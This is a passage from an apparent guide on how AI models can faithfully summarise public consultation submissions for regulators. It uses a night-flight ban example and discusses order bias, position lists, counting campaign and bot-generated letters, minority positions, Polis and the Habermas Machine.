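| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
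| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

When summarising the debate in one pass, the Claude models represented the first speakers best. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and often left out the middle of the debate entirely. GPT-5 represented the speakers much more evenly. Hierarchical summarising reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, as Cunningham and colleagues conclude, but only with the two-level method. Even then, the first speakers lost some of their advantage when the middle ones gained. The one-level method barely helped the Claude models, and it made the last speakers' advantage much larger with Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Summarising each speech separately is therefore not enough, because the order effect can return when the model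 merges the summaries.

The instruction to give equal attention did not reduce the order effect in any model. With GPT-5, it lowered every speaker's score, from 0.50 to 0.32 for the first speaker and from 0.42 to 0.28 for the middle one.

Other differences remained with the better method. Left-of-centre parties fared better in the Claude models' summaries and in Phi-4's hierarchical ones. The Claude summaries included more of what these parties' members had said, but showed little sign of misrepresenting the other parties. Speakers of less widely used languages fared worse, even when the model worked from the official English translation. The models may not have caused all of this gap, because the translations may have lost content and the scoring is less reliable in those languages.

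All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's more even results suggest the order effect may be shrinking. Developers can easily test for it by shuffling the submissions and summarising them again. If a position appears in only one of the two summaries, its inclusion depends on chance.

### Listing key points before writing

*Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared one-pass summaries with summaries written from extracted key points. It used 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles, and measured how many questions about the articles a reader could answer from the summary. In its main method, a model extracted the key points from each article, a statistical procedure selected points that differed from one another, and the model wrote the summary from those points.

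This raised the share of answerable questions from 48% to 59% for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 24% to 37% for Llama 3.1, and from 55% to 58% for GPT-4o. The summaries did not get longer. When the models received all the key points without a selection, Claude improved almost as much and Llama gained about ten percentage points, but GPT-4o did slightly worse than when it summarized in one pass. On a larger set of questions, the full list hardly improved any model's results.

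Extracting the points is therefore not enough. A model that has to turn a long list into a short text will drop some points without showing which ones. The statistical procedure makes the selection explicit, but it selects for variety, so for official summaries a person has to decide which points could change a decision. The best method also left about 40% of the original questions unanswerable, so somebody still needs to check the draft.

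### The position list

These results, and the legal requirements for summaries, point to a procedure with six steps:

1. Extract the positions from each submission separately, with a quotation for each.
2. Merge entries that ask for the same thing for the same reason.
3. Keep the merged entries in a list, with source references to every submission behind them.
4. Mark the material points.
5. Write the summary from the list.
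6. Check the draft against the list.

For the night-flight consultation, part of the list might look like this:

| Position and reason | Submissions | Source reference | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban night flights, because the noise disturbs sleep | 240 campaign letters, 90 individual letters | Campaign text, paragraph 1; individual letters by number | Yes |
| Do not ban them, because 3,000 jobs would go | 40 letters from freight firms and workers | Freight report, page 14; disputed in the residents' health study, page 6 | Yes |
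| No side taken; the draft does not exempt emergency medical flights | 6 hospitals | Letters 31, 88, 140, 203, 287 and 391 | Yes |
| Build a second car park | 2 of the individual letters | Letters 66 and 172 | No |

**Extraction** takes one run of the model for each different text. The 240 campaign letters are identical, so the 400 submissions require 161 runs. The model reads each text once, as it would in a single pass, and the extra processing comes from repeating the instructions and writing out the entries. *Traceable by Design* describes a system that did this for 4,322 submissions to the EU's Digital Fairness Act consultation, using one of OpenAI's smallest models. Every entry had to include a verbatim quotation, and 99.1% of the 20,951 quotations matched the source. A match proves that the submitter wrote those words, but not that the model understood them or found everything else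 in the letter.

Some content may never reach the model. The EU system scored paragraphs from PDF files by length and proportion of alphabetic characters, subtracted points for digits, and skipped those that scored too low. The developers had also removed attachments such as academic papers by hand. In the night-flight case, similar rules might discard a table of job losses or a health study attached to a letter. The EU system logs every paragraph it skips, so someone can check them. Roughly 135 submissions ended up with no entries, and a reviewer should read those first. But no log will show when the model reads a letter and overlooks one of its points.

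The questions put to the model also affect what a summary leaves out. A form with only a for-or-against question about the ban has no place for the hospitals' point. The headings in the parliamentary study work better, because the model could leave the hospitals' "position" empty and still record their point under "issue" and "proposal". The EU system recorded topics without positions, so officials cannot tell from the label "Age Verification" whether a submitter wants it. But the model could add topics to the seven the developers had defined. About 11% of the entries fell outside those seven, including concerns about digital ownership and about payment companies acting as censors, which a fixed list would have missed.

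**Merging** requires more human work. The EU system's model produced 1,458 different labels for new topics, many of them near-duplicates, and the finished dashboard has 224. Too much merging hides a position inside a larger one, and the only sign is that submitters quoted under the same entry want different things. When in doubt, it is safer to leave two entries separate, because anyone can see that a list is long and repetitive, and nothing is lost. A reviewer should also read the quotations in each merged entry that least resemble the rest.

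**Keeping the list** takes little work if the system keeps the source references from the beginning. Adding them afterwards is riskier, because a model can then find a passage that seems to fit a sentence it has already written. References can also get lost during merging. One sign of this is an entry that is attributed to six submissions but links to only one. The list is also the place to record disputes, so that the freight firms' job figure stays linked to the study that challenges it.

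Someone who knows the decision and the statute behind it should **mark the material points**. This may take an hour or two for a few dozen entries. A model can suggest candidates, but the official has the duty to consider material points. The most likely mistake is to judge entries by how many letters they appear in and pass over one that appears in only six. This mistake won't be visible in the list, so a second person should mark the list independently and the two should discuss every difference.

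**Writing** takes the least work, because the list is much shorter than the submissions. The instructions should require every marked point to appear and specify which other points the model may omit or combine. The model can still drop a point or make it vaguer, and neither error will be visible in a fluent text.

**Checking the draft** means asking, for each marked entry, whether the draft reports it. This gives the checker a specific point to look for, whereas judge models are bad at answering the open question "is anything missing?" A model can do most of the checking with a short run per entry, but it may accept a vague sentence as a match. In a stricter test, which uses the method from the parliamentary study, a person or model that has seen only the draft says what the hospitals want, and the checker compares the answer with the list.

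### Where the hospitals' point gets lost

The six hospital letters can drop out at any step, but most of the failures leave a trace.

| Step | How the point gets lost | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The form asks only "for or against", and the model records six neutral letters | Six entries contain no request and no reason |
| Merging | The model puts the point under "health", with letters about sleep | Some quotations under "health" are about air ambulances |
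| Keeping the list | Five of the six references disappear | The count and the references do not match |
| Marking | The reviewer thinks six letters are too few to matter | A second reviewer marks the entry |
| Writing | The draft says that some respondents raised health concerns | The check against the list |
| Checking | The checker accepts "health concerns" as a match | A reader of the draft cannot say what the hospitals want |

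A one-pass summary can lose the point in the same ways, but there are no entries, references or marks to inspect.

Summarizing in one pass is faster and needs no staff time for merging and marking. The model also processes all the submissions together, so it may detect contradictions between them. For a dispute between two parties with five written submissions, one pass with a good current model may be adequate, especially if both sides can correct the result. With hundreds of submissions, a recent model's one-pass summary might still read as well as one written from a list, but the list is worth the extra work mainly because people can check it.

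Another way to save money is to summarise only a sample. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) tests this on product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts, with samples chosen to preserve the mix of topics. Someone choosing a hotel loses little if a rare complaint is missing. But a random sample of 40 night-flight submissions would miss every hospital letter 53% of the time. Sampling by topic would help only if the system had already recognised medical flights as a separate topic.

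None of these studies tests all six steps together on contested submissions, so nobody knows how many omissions the full procedure would prevent. Extraction is the weakest step, because the final check compares the draft with the list and cannot find anything missing from the list. Somebody therefore has to reread some of the original submissions. A better plan than random sampling is to start with the letters that produced few entries or had low coverage scores, and to read every letter from any kind of submitter that appears only a few times. Here that means six hospital letters, which would take a member of staff less than an hour. A random sample of 20 of the 400 letters would include at least one from a hospital only about 27% of the time.

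## Reporting how much support and evidence each position has

A position list shows what submitters want and why, but not how much weight the official should give each position. "Weight" can mean how many people hold a position, how many independently written texts argue for it, or how good its evidence is. A position can rank high on one measure and low on another, so an official who reads "strong support" can't tell which one the writer means.

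In the night-flight consultation, 240 of the 400 submissions are copies of one campaign letter, so counting people gives a different result from counting distinct texts.

| Position | Submissions | Share of 400 | Distinct texts | Share of 161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the ban | 330 | 82.5% | 91 | 56.5% |
| Against the ban | 40 | 10.0% | 40 | 24.8% |
| For a partial curfew | 24 | 6.0% | 24 | 14.9% |
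| No side taken; exemption missing | 6 | 1.5% | 6 | 3.7% |

Supporters of the ban outnumber opponents by about eight to one if every submission is counted, and by little more than two to one if the campaign letter is counted only once. Neither ratio is evidence of whether 3,000 jobs would be lost.

### Why officials need all three

The case for going by evidence is that a consultation gathers reasons, not votes. American agencies must consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises them on procedure. The 240th copy of a letter presents no new matter. A study of noise and health is equally sound whether one person or ten thousand people submit it. Officials who go by numbers also give more influence to groups with longer mailing lists.

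But evidence can't settle whether sleep matters more than jobs. The regulator has to choose, and the choice is easier to defend if the people who must live with it accept it. Each of the 240 signers has told the regulator she wants the ban, which is information about consent even if she gave no argument. Ignoring signers would also favour people with the time and confidence to write their own letters. An article from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, argues that agencies should take such mass expressions of preference more seriously.

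Summaries should count independently written texts separately from copies of a form letter, because each writer may know something different. Ninety residents who write their own letters can describe ninety different bedrooms, so they may provide more information than 240 copies of one letter. A separate count also limits how much a single organiser can inflate the apparent support for a position. However, it partly depends on who likes writing letters.

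The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends that an agency's published total include identical comments, and that agencies with the resources also report the number of identical comments separately. It expressly takes no view on how much the number of comments should matter. A summary should report both counts and describe the evidence for each position alongside them. Combining the counts and the evidence into one score would require deciding how many letters a health study is worth, and an assistant has no basis for deciding that.

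### Campaign letters

The European Commission's consultation on sustainable corporate governance, which ran from October 2020 to February 2021, drew 472,066 responses. Only 855 of them came from outside organised campaigns, according to *Campaigns and Consultations* (Russetti, EIPA). *Campaigns and Consultations* also recounts how the Commission's first report on the results left out a petition with more than 120,000 signatures. The Commission later added the number but refused to describe what the campaigns wanted, because its guidelines reserve that for a later, fuller report. The campaigners objected that this created a two-tier system.

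The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, thought that leaving out the content of campaign responses could discourage organisations from campaigning. The Commission had a good reason to analyse the campaigns separately, since 855 individual answers would disappear among 472,066, but it did not need to leave out what the campaigns said. Markeviciute (2026) reports that the Commission has been reviewing its rules on consultation, so the guidelines may change.

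For the night-flight ban, a summary could put it this way:

> Of 400 submissions, 330 (82.5%) support the ban. Of these, 240 are copies of a letter organised by a residents' group, whose signers say that night flights disturb their sleep. The other 90 supporters wrote their own letters. If the campaign letter counts once, 91 of 161 distinct texts (56.5%) support the ban.

This wording gives the total first, so it counts the signers as people, and the regulator learns what they want and who organised them. "Although 330 submissions back the ban, most are merely form letters" is based on the same numbers but makes it easy for the regulator to disregard the 240 people who signed those letters.

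The political scientist Steven Balla argued in Nextgov's *Fighting bots and comment spam* (2020) that most mass-comment campaigns in the United States come from legitimate advocacy groups. Some organisers, however, have an interest that signers don't disclose. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual vapers' submissions on Australian reforms used text from a tobacco and vaping industry campaign, which got around the rules on declaring conflicts of interest. A summary should therefore name each campaign's organiser where known, whichever side the campaign supports.

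### The Wild Rivers case

An Australian court had to consider how closely officials must read campaign letters after Queensland's natural resources minister, Stephen Robertson, gave three river systems on Cape York environmental protection in 2009. The state's Wild Rivers Act required him to consider every properly made submission. There were 3,602, and 2,577 of them (71.5%) came through the website of the Wilderness Society, a conservation group. All of those supported protection, but some signers had written their own introductions. The department never checked how much the letters differed, according to Mondaq's *You really must properly read your government briefs*.

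The Wik, Umpila and Lama Lama peoples of Cape York challenged the decision. Robertson testified that he had read submissions before he signed on 31 March, but the public servant in charge of the programme testified that the submissions reached the minister's office only on 1 April. In 2014, Justice Greenwood of the Federal Court found that the minister had not considered any of the submissions, and the challengers won. Cape York Partnership's *Cape York’s Wild Rivers victory* quotes his finding that the declarations were "a function of urgently delivering on an election promise".

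Greenwood also thought the minister would not have had to consider each of the 2,577 letters, because the differences between them were insignificant and, under *Peko-Wallsend*, ministers may overlook trivial matters. But he did not have to decide the point, and Mondaq notes that he gave no guidance on how different a letter must be before it needs separate attention. A department that relied on his view without checking the introductions would be taking a risk. It would have little excuse now that a program can remove the shared text in seconds and leave only what each signer added.

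The 71.5% figure also did not show what people living by the rivers wanted. They did not all agree. According to The Conversation's *Fighting for their country inside the battle for Cape York*, the dispute caused a rift between Aboriginal groups on Cape York and others around the Gulf of Carpentaria. A summary of such submissions should break down the count by type of submitter and not report "the Aboriginal view" as if there were only one.

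### Automated and machine-written submissions

The Administrative Conference of the United States distinguishes three kinds of comments: mass comments, which many members of the public send; computer-generated comments, whose substance comes from software; and falsely attributed comments, which are submitted under the names of people who did not send them. A campaign can involve all three, but they call for different treatment.

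Britain's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping is the clearest recent case of automated responses. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses, of which officials excluded 90,835 as the work of bots. The excluded responses did not fit the path that people take through the online form, and many duplicates arrived in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that four in five of the remaining respondents supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, support would have been about one in five at most.

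Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the flagged responses consisted entirely of ticked boxes. An assistant that read only the written answers would have had nothing from them to examine. The Bath study could not independently verify the department's classification, which is a reason for officials to publish how many responses they exclude and why.

A campaign in southern California was harder to judge. In 2025, more than 20,000 emails opposed a plan by the regional air-quality agency to put fees on gas heaters. They were sent through CiviClick, a company that offers AI help with writing customised letters, although it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders.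 Of the five who replied, two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of disowned emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. That was enough to justify a larger check, but not to draw a conclusion about the whole campaign. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have since asked for an investigation.

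Customised letters can inflate the count of distinct texts. If the night-flight organiser had given each of the 240 signers a differently worded letter, the number of distinct texts would have risen from 161 to 400, and support among them from 56.5% to 82.5%, with no new people or reasons. The position list is less vulnerable because differences in wording do not create new entries. An assistant can also point out that 240 letters make the same argument in the same order, which suggests a common source.

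Machine-written text doesn't prove that the sender is fake, though. A senior Labour Party caseworker says that half of the emails her team receives are now AI-generated in some form, according to *The Guardian* (2026), Kommersant's Russian account of the British newspaper's reporting. Many of those senders are presumably real people with real problems. A resident who tells a chatbot that planes keep her awake, and lets it write the letter, still wants the ban. The headcount should depend on whether she agreed to send the letter.

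A large number of responses doesn't prove fraud. An opinion piece in The Critic makes this point about 18,480 responses to an EU consultation on tobacco taxes, arguing that people respond when a proposal affects their daily lives.

### Who chooses to respond

Even if every submission is genuine, respondents are not a cross-section of the public. In the British vaping consultation, 24.3% of individual respondents were aged 45 to 54, compared with 13.2% of the population. Only 2.4% were 75 or over, compared with 8.7% of the population. The European Commission's *Stakeholder consultation* (2023), a chapter of guidance for its staff, warns that consultation results are not statistically representative, though readers may assume they are. A large number of responses does not make them representative. The EU's consultation on changing the clocks drew 4.6 million responses, a record at the time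 according to the EU auditors' *Special Report*, but they came from only about 1% of the population.

A summary should therefore say that 82.5% of submissions support the night-flight ban, not that 82.5% of residents do. If the regulator needs to know what residents in general think, a survey of a random sample would be a much better guide.

The same guidance includes an exception for cases where nearly everyone in an affected group responds, such as all the manufacturers of a product. If the region around the airport has six hospitals, the six letters are 1.5% of the submissions but represent every hospital there. A summary can report both figures by adding one clause.

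### Numbers, order and space

Words such as "many", "some" and "often" have no agreed numerical meaning. The Isle of Man Government's *Consultation on the Vapour Products Bill 2023* reports that supportive responses "often expressed concern" about vaping by children, then gives the number as 17, in a consultation that received 308 submissions. The UK government wrote that a "large majority" supported a smokefree generation. On the central question of raising the age of sale, 63.2% agreed and 32.2% disagreed. Readers can correct the impression in both cases because the figures are given, but Canada's summary of its AI consultation gave no such figures.

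The simplest way to report support is to give the count and the total, as in "17 of 308 submissions". Percentages can sway readers, so they should appear only with the count. The number of people who raised a point is also different from the number who agree with it. For example, six of the 400 night-flight submissions mention medical flights, and none opposes an exemption for them.

A summary should give each point as much space as it takes to explain. If a 400-word summary divided its space in proportion to the number of submissions, supporters of the ban would get 330 words to say that noise keeps them awake, and the hospitals would get six, too few to explain the missing exemption.

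The order of positions also affects how an official reads them, since each later position may seem like a reply to the first. A sensible rule is to organize the summary by the questions the official has to decide, and to start each question with the position that has the most submissions. The summary should state this rule so that readers don't think the writer favors the position listed first.

### Evidence of unequal quality

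Kiwiblog's *This would be a good use of AI*, a post on a New Zealand political blog, lists what a summary of submissions should report: the arguments for and against, proposed changes, who supports them and the overall sentiment. The list is useful but leaves out the quality of the evidence. A writer who follows it could create false balance by presenting two claims as equally well supported when one rests on a careful study and the other on a guess.

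In the night-flight case, writing "Experts disagree about job losses" could create false balance. Suppose the freight firms' report counted people who work only by day in its estimate of lost jobs. The summary should say so: "The freight firms' report predicts 3,000 lost jobs. It counts all staff at firms with night flights, including day workers, and the residents' health study disputes this method." The regulator can then see why the figure is probably too high. The summary should not dismiss the report because freight firms produced it, since their interest is a reason to check the method but does not show that it is wrong.

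A large number of submissions can also draw attention away from evidence. Staff at the Californian agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma, but the board rejected them seven to five. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but there were other reasons to vote no. Opponents objected to the cost to households, the campaign's organiser says that almost 40 local governments objected, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. A faithful summary for the board would have included the health estimate and how staff arrived at it, the objections about cost, the number of emails, and what the check on their senders found.

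### What the assistant should leave to the official

Even a simple count requires decisions about how to classify submissions. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation had a language model sort 22,821 submissions on a proposed bill into supporting, partially supporting, opposing and unclear, while staff read 939 of them to identify themes, according to RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025). In the night-flight case, the 24 letters for a partial curfew are hard to classify. Counting them as support would raise support for the ban from 82.5% to 88.5%, while counting them as opposition would raise opposition from 10% to 16%. The assistant should report them in a separate row.

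When AI summarises submissions, it should make only judgements that the official could check against them, not ones that the official could accept only by agreeing with a view about what ought to count. David Wilson, the senior official of New Zealand's House of Representatives, told RNZ that he would not trust AI to make judgements. That is too broad for this task, because nobody can summarise without judging what belongs together.

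| Question | The assistant | The official |
|---|---|---|
| How much support is there? | Counts submissions and distinct texts and reports both | Decides how much numbers should matter |
| Are the senders real? | Reports warning signs and recalculates without the suspect submissions | Decides whether to investigate or exclude them |
| Is a study sound? | Describes its method, funding and any error that readers can check | Decides which study to rely on, with expert advice if necessary |
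| Does a submitter have an interest? | States the interest | Decides whether it reduces the weight of the submission |

Britain's vaping consultation is a good example of the last row. Officials received 307 responses from people or organisations with declared links to the tobacco industry. They summarised these views but gave them no weight in the decision, citing a World Health Organization treaty that protects health policy from the industry. Readers could still see what the respondents had said and the legal reason for disregarding it.

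When the assistant leaves a judgement to the regulator, it should also show how much the result depends on it. Suppose 60 of the 240 campaign letters arrived from one internet address within a minute. They might come from a bot, or from an organiser who collected signatures at a public meeting and uploaded them together. The assistant can report both explanations and add that support for the ban is 82.5% with these letters (330 of 400) and 79.4% without them (270 of 340). The regulator may then decide that the letters aren't worth investigating.

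## Deciding when a minority position must be reported

Even with accurate counts, an assistant needs an explicit rule for which positions to include in a summary. Positions that few people hold are most at risk of being left out, and language models already tend to under-represent them, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position*. The assistant could report every position above a certain level of support, give positions space in proportion to their support, include every distinct position, or include any material position, however few people hold it.

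The table applies these rules to the smaller positions in the night-flight consultation.

| Rule | Freight firms and workers (40) | Partial curfew (24) | Hospitals (6) | Second car park (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% of submissions | In | In | Out | Out |
| In proportion, with five statements | No claim | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| A place for every distinct position | In | In | In | In |
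| Anything material | In | In | In | Out |

### A size threshold

A threshold is the easiest rule to apply and to check. If the regulator announces in advance that the summary will report every position found in at least 5% of submissions, nobody can accuse the summariser of favouritism, and the summary omits stray remarks. A threshold works well when rare answers matter little, such as when residents are choosing between three designs for a bus shelter.

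A percentage threshold works badly when a few people know something that the rest do not. Five per cent of 400 submissions is 20, so the six hospitals are left out. A threshold of 1%, or four submissions, would include them, but it would have excluded them if only three had written. Merging submissions can also distort the result, since the hospitals' point would easily pass the threshold if it were hidden in an entry with the letters about sleep.

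### Representation in proportion to numbers

Proportional representation suits a reader who wants to know what a population thinks. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) defines it precisely for summaries. If *n* people give their opinions and the summary has *k* statements, each statement stands for *n/k* people. Roughly, any group of at least *n/k* people who agree is entitled to a statement that represents them.

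The actual condition, which they call balanced justified representation, is slightly weaker. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be the rating that person *i* would give statement $\alpha$ for how well it captures their view. A matching $\omega$ assigns each person one statement from the summary, so that every statement has *n/k* people, rounded up or down. The summary passes if there is a matching for which no group $S$, possible statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ meet all of these conditions:

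$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

A large enough group has a complaint if all its members would rate the same statement at $\theta$ or higher, but each has been matched to a statement they rate below $\theta$. The group has no complaint if at least one member is matched to a statement they rate at $\theta$ or higher, even if the others are badly matched.

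To build such a summary, the process looks for a group of *n/k* people and a statement, chosen so that the lowest rating anyone in the group would give it is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the summary, sets those people aside and repeats. A language model writes the candidate statements and predicts the ratings. In a pilot, Fish and colleagues condensed the views of 100 Americans on abortion into five statements and showed them to 100 other people. Of these, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for five statements the model wrote directly. Five people gave the top rating to a statement missing from the summary, which called for criminalising abortion in all cases, and rated their matched statement lower. The condition allows that omission because a group needed 20 people.

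For the night-flight consultation, *n* is 400, so with five statements a group needs 80 people. The 330 supporters of the ban fill four statements, with ten people left over. Those ten, the 40 freight submissions, the 24 for a curfew and the six hospitals make up the last 80. The fifth statement may report any of their positions, but the condition does not require a particular one. The process would look for a statement that all 80 could accept, which would probably be vague. So neither the hospitals nor the freight firms and workers, with 10% of the submissions, are entitled to have their position reported. If the campaign letter counts only once, a group needs 33 of the 161 distinct texts, so the freight side qualifies but the hospitals still do not. With all 400 submissions counted, the hospitals would have a claim only in a summary of at least 67 statements.

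A later version by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also called *Generative Social Choice*, replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that each group controls a share of the words. In a 1,000-word summary, supporters of the ban would control 825 words and the hospitals 15. The hospitals' share is just enough to say "The draft does not exempt emergency medical flights, which would have to stop at night", but not to say who pointed it out.

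Splitting the submissions into batches weakens even this guarantee. Fish and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee proportional representation in every case if the model that writes the statements sees at most $\frac{n}{k}(1-\frac{1}{k})$ people at a time. Here the limit is 64, so batches of fifty are too small. The model might find a different narrow statement that suits each batch perfectly and never write the one that people in all the batches share. Fish and colleagues think that real opinions are rarely so scattered, and show that large enough random samples are sufficient when they aren't.

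Better models would make the ratings more accurate but would not help the hospitals. The rule is meant to show how opinion is distributed, whereas the hospitals' letters matter because of a gap in the draft. An official therefore needs a separate test for whether a submission is material.

### A place for every position

Requiring a summary to include every distinct position is sensible when there are few of them, as in a tribunal case with two sides. This also protects positions whose importance the summariser doesn't understand, since nobody has to judge importance.

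With more submitters, the summary becomes too long. The EU's Digital Fairness Act consultation still had 224 topics after merging. Giving every position equal space can also create false balance. In an example from Boehmer and colleagues, nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. They call a summary that gives each opinion one statement of equal length "highly misleading". Printing the number of people who hold each opinion next to its statement would correct much of that impression, but a summary of 224 topics would still be too long to read.

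### Anything material, whatever its size

Materiality is the only one of the four rules that starts from the decision, and it is the closest to the legal tests. Under this rule, the summary includes the hospitals' point and omits the car park because it has no bearing on night flights.

The rule's weakness is that somebody has to judge what is material, and outsiders cannot check that judgement as easily as they can check a percentage. The department that drafted the ban may prefer to think the missing exemption is unimportant. The rule can also miss plain opposition. If 40 residents wrote only "I am against this", they would add no argument, but the regulator should still know about them.

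The best solution is to combine the rules:

- The summary reports every material point, however few people make it.
- It also reports every position above a published threshold. The threshold can add a position but never remove one.
- Every other position stays in the position list, which is attached to the summary.
- Each position appears with its count.

### How Polis treats dissent

Some systems look for what people agree on, and an official might be tempted to use their output as a summary. Polis is an online platform on which participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Governments have used it for national policy in Taiwan and elsewhere. It sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes and can rank statements by group-aware consensus, which Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI*. For a statement *s*, the score is

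$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Polis scores a statement by estimating the probability that a random member of each group agrees with it, then multiplying those probabilities. If very few members of one group agree, the score is close to zero, so a large majority by itself cannot put a statement at the top of the ranking.

Suppose the night-flight submitters had voted on Polis and formed two groups, the 330 supporters of the ban and the 70 others. With invented percentages, the scores might look like this:

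| Statement | Supporters who agree | Others who agree | All who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all night flights | 95% | 5% | 79% | 0.05 |
| Do not ban night flights | 5% | 60% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Exempt emergency medical flights | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |

The hospitals' point comes first, although only six submitters raised it. But ranking it first works only if the other submitters can vote on it. Letters to a regulator don't include votes on other submitters' points, so a model would have to guess how they would vote.

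The main dispute does not appear at the top of the ranking, because each side rejects the other's position. Polis makes up for this by also showing which statements distinguish each group. When a proposal is contested, the official needs those statements at least as much as the agreed ones. This protects very small minorities less, since six hospitals would probably not form their own group.

Turning the scores into a list also requires a cut-off. Huang and colleagues used Polis to collect principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans, and kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the AI company Anthropic's existing set of principles. This produced a cut-off of 0.723, and they acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for it. With their two groups, a statement needed about 85% agreement in each. With five groups, the same level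 of agreement would score only 0.44, so a cut-off from one consultation cannot simply be reused in another.

### How the Habermas Machine treats dissent

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that a whole group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Participants first write their opinions in private. One model drafts group statements, another predicts how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election selects the best. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

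Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. Outside raters saw no significant difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority view.

Tessler and colleagues also measured where each text lay on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, apparently because the first statements leaned towards the majority and the minorities objected.

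This is encouraging for mediation, but it is little evidence about summaries of submissions. The extra weight came after participants had a chance to object, which people who write to a regulator rarely get. A lone dissenter in a group of five is 20% of the group, so the experiment did not test minorities as small as 1.5%. A scale from agreement to disagreement also cannot represent the hospitals, which take no side.

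The aim is different too. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6% during the process. That is a good result for a mediator, but a summariser has to report the disagreement that exists. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the design does not allow a discussion to end without agreement or with the finding that the positions are irreconcilable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe, who thinks that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. The 2024 paper partly anticipated this, pointing out that a group statement can describe a range of views and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". But the system selects statements for the endorsement they are predicted to get, and a vague statement may get more than an exact account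 of a dispute.

The developers see this risk in large groups. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn of "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They note that a different voting rule could give minorities more influence, and suggest that people find common ground at tables of ten before the results are merged. With 400 submitters, the hospitals would sit at no more than six of the forty tables, probably outnumbered at each, and their point could be lost in any merger.

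### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

Intelligence agencies have more experience of reporting dissent to officials who must act. In the United States, the agencies write joint assessments called National Intelligence Estimates, in which an agency can record its disagreement. The October 2002 estimate concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought the evidence inadequate and declined to predict when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon.

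Part of the dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies believed they were for enriching uranium. The bureau accepted the view of Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to this and more likely meant for artillery rockets. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme.

The estimate named the bureau and gave its reasons near the front. But the bureau also did not believe reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and the estimate put that dissent in a text box about 60 pages from the passage on uranium. The public version of the estimate said only that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It did not name the bureau or the Energy Department, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own experts on enrichment.

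This dissent proved right, which shows that the number of agencies behind a judgement is a poor guide to the evidence for it. One case does not show that dissenters are usually right, and this dissent did not prevent the war. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require evaluation of the agencies' analysis.

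The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, has since set common standards. It last reapproved them in June 2023, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) states that analysts should tell readers about significant differences in judgement. They should also assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event could have a large impact. Neither standard requires a minimum number of analysts to hold the view.

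### What a dissent note contains

A useful note on a minority position tells the official who holds it, what their reason is, what would follow if they were right, and where to read more. For the hospitals, it could read:

> Six hospitals, which take no side on the ban, write that the draft does not exempt emergency medical flights (letters 31, 88, 140, 203, 287 and 391). If they are right, the ban would stop air ambulances from flying at night.

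Naming the hospitals lets the regulator see that the point comes from people likely to know about medical flights. The reason gives the regulator something to check, in this case whether the draft contains an exemption. The consequence shows why the check matters. The assistant should take this from the submissions, or say in the note that it is an inference.

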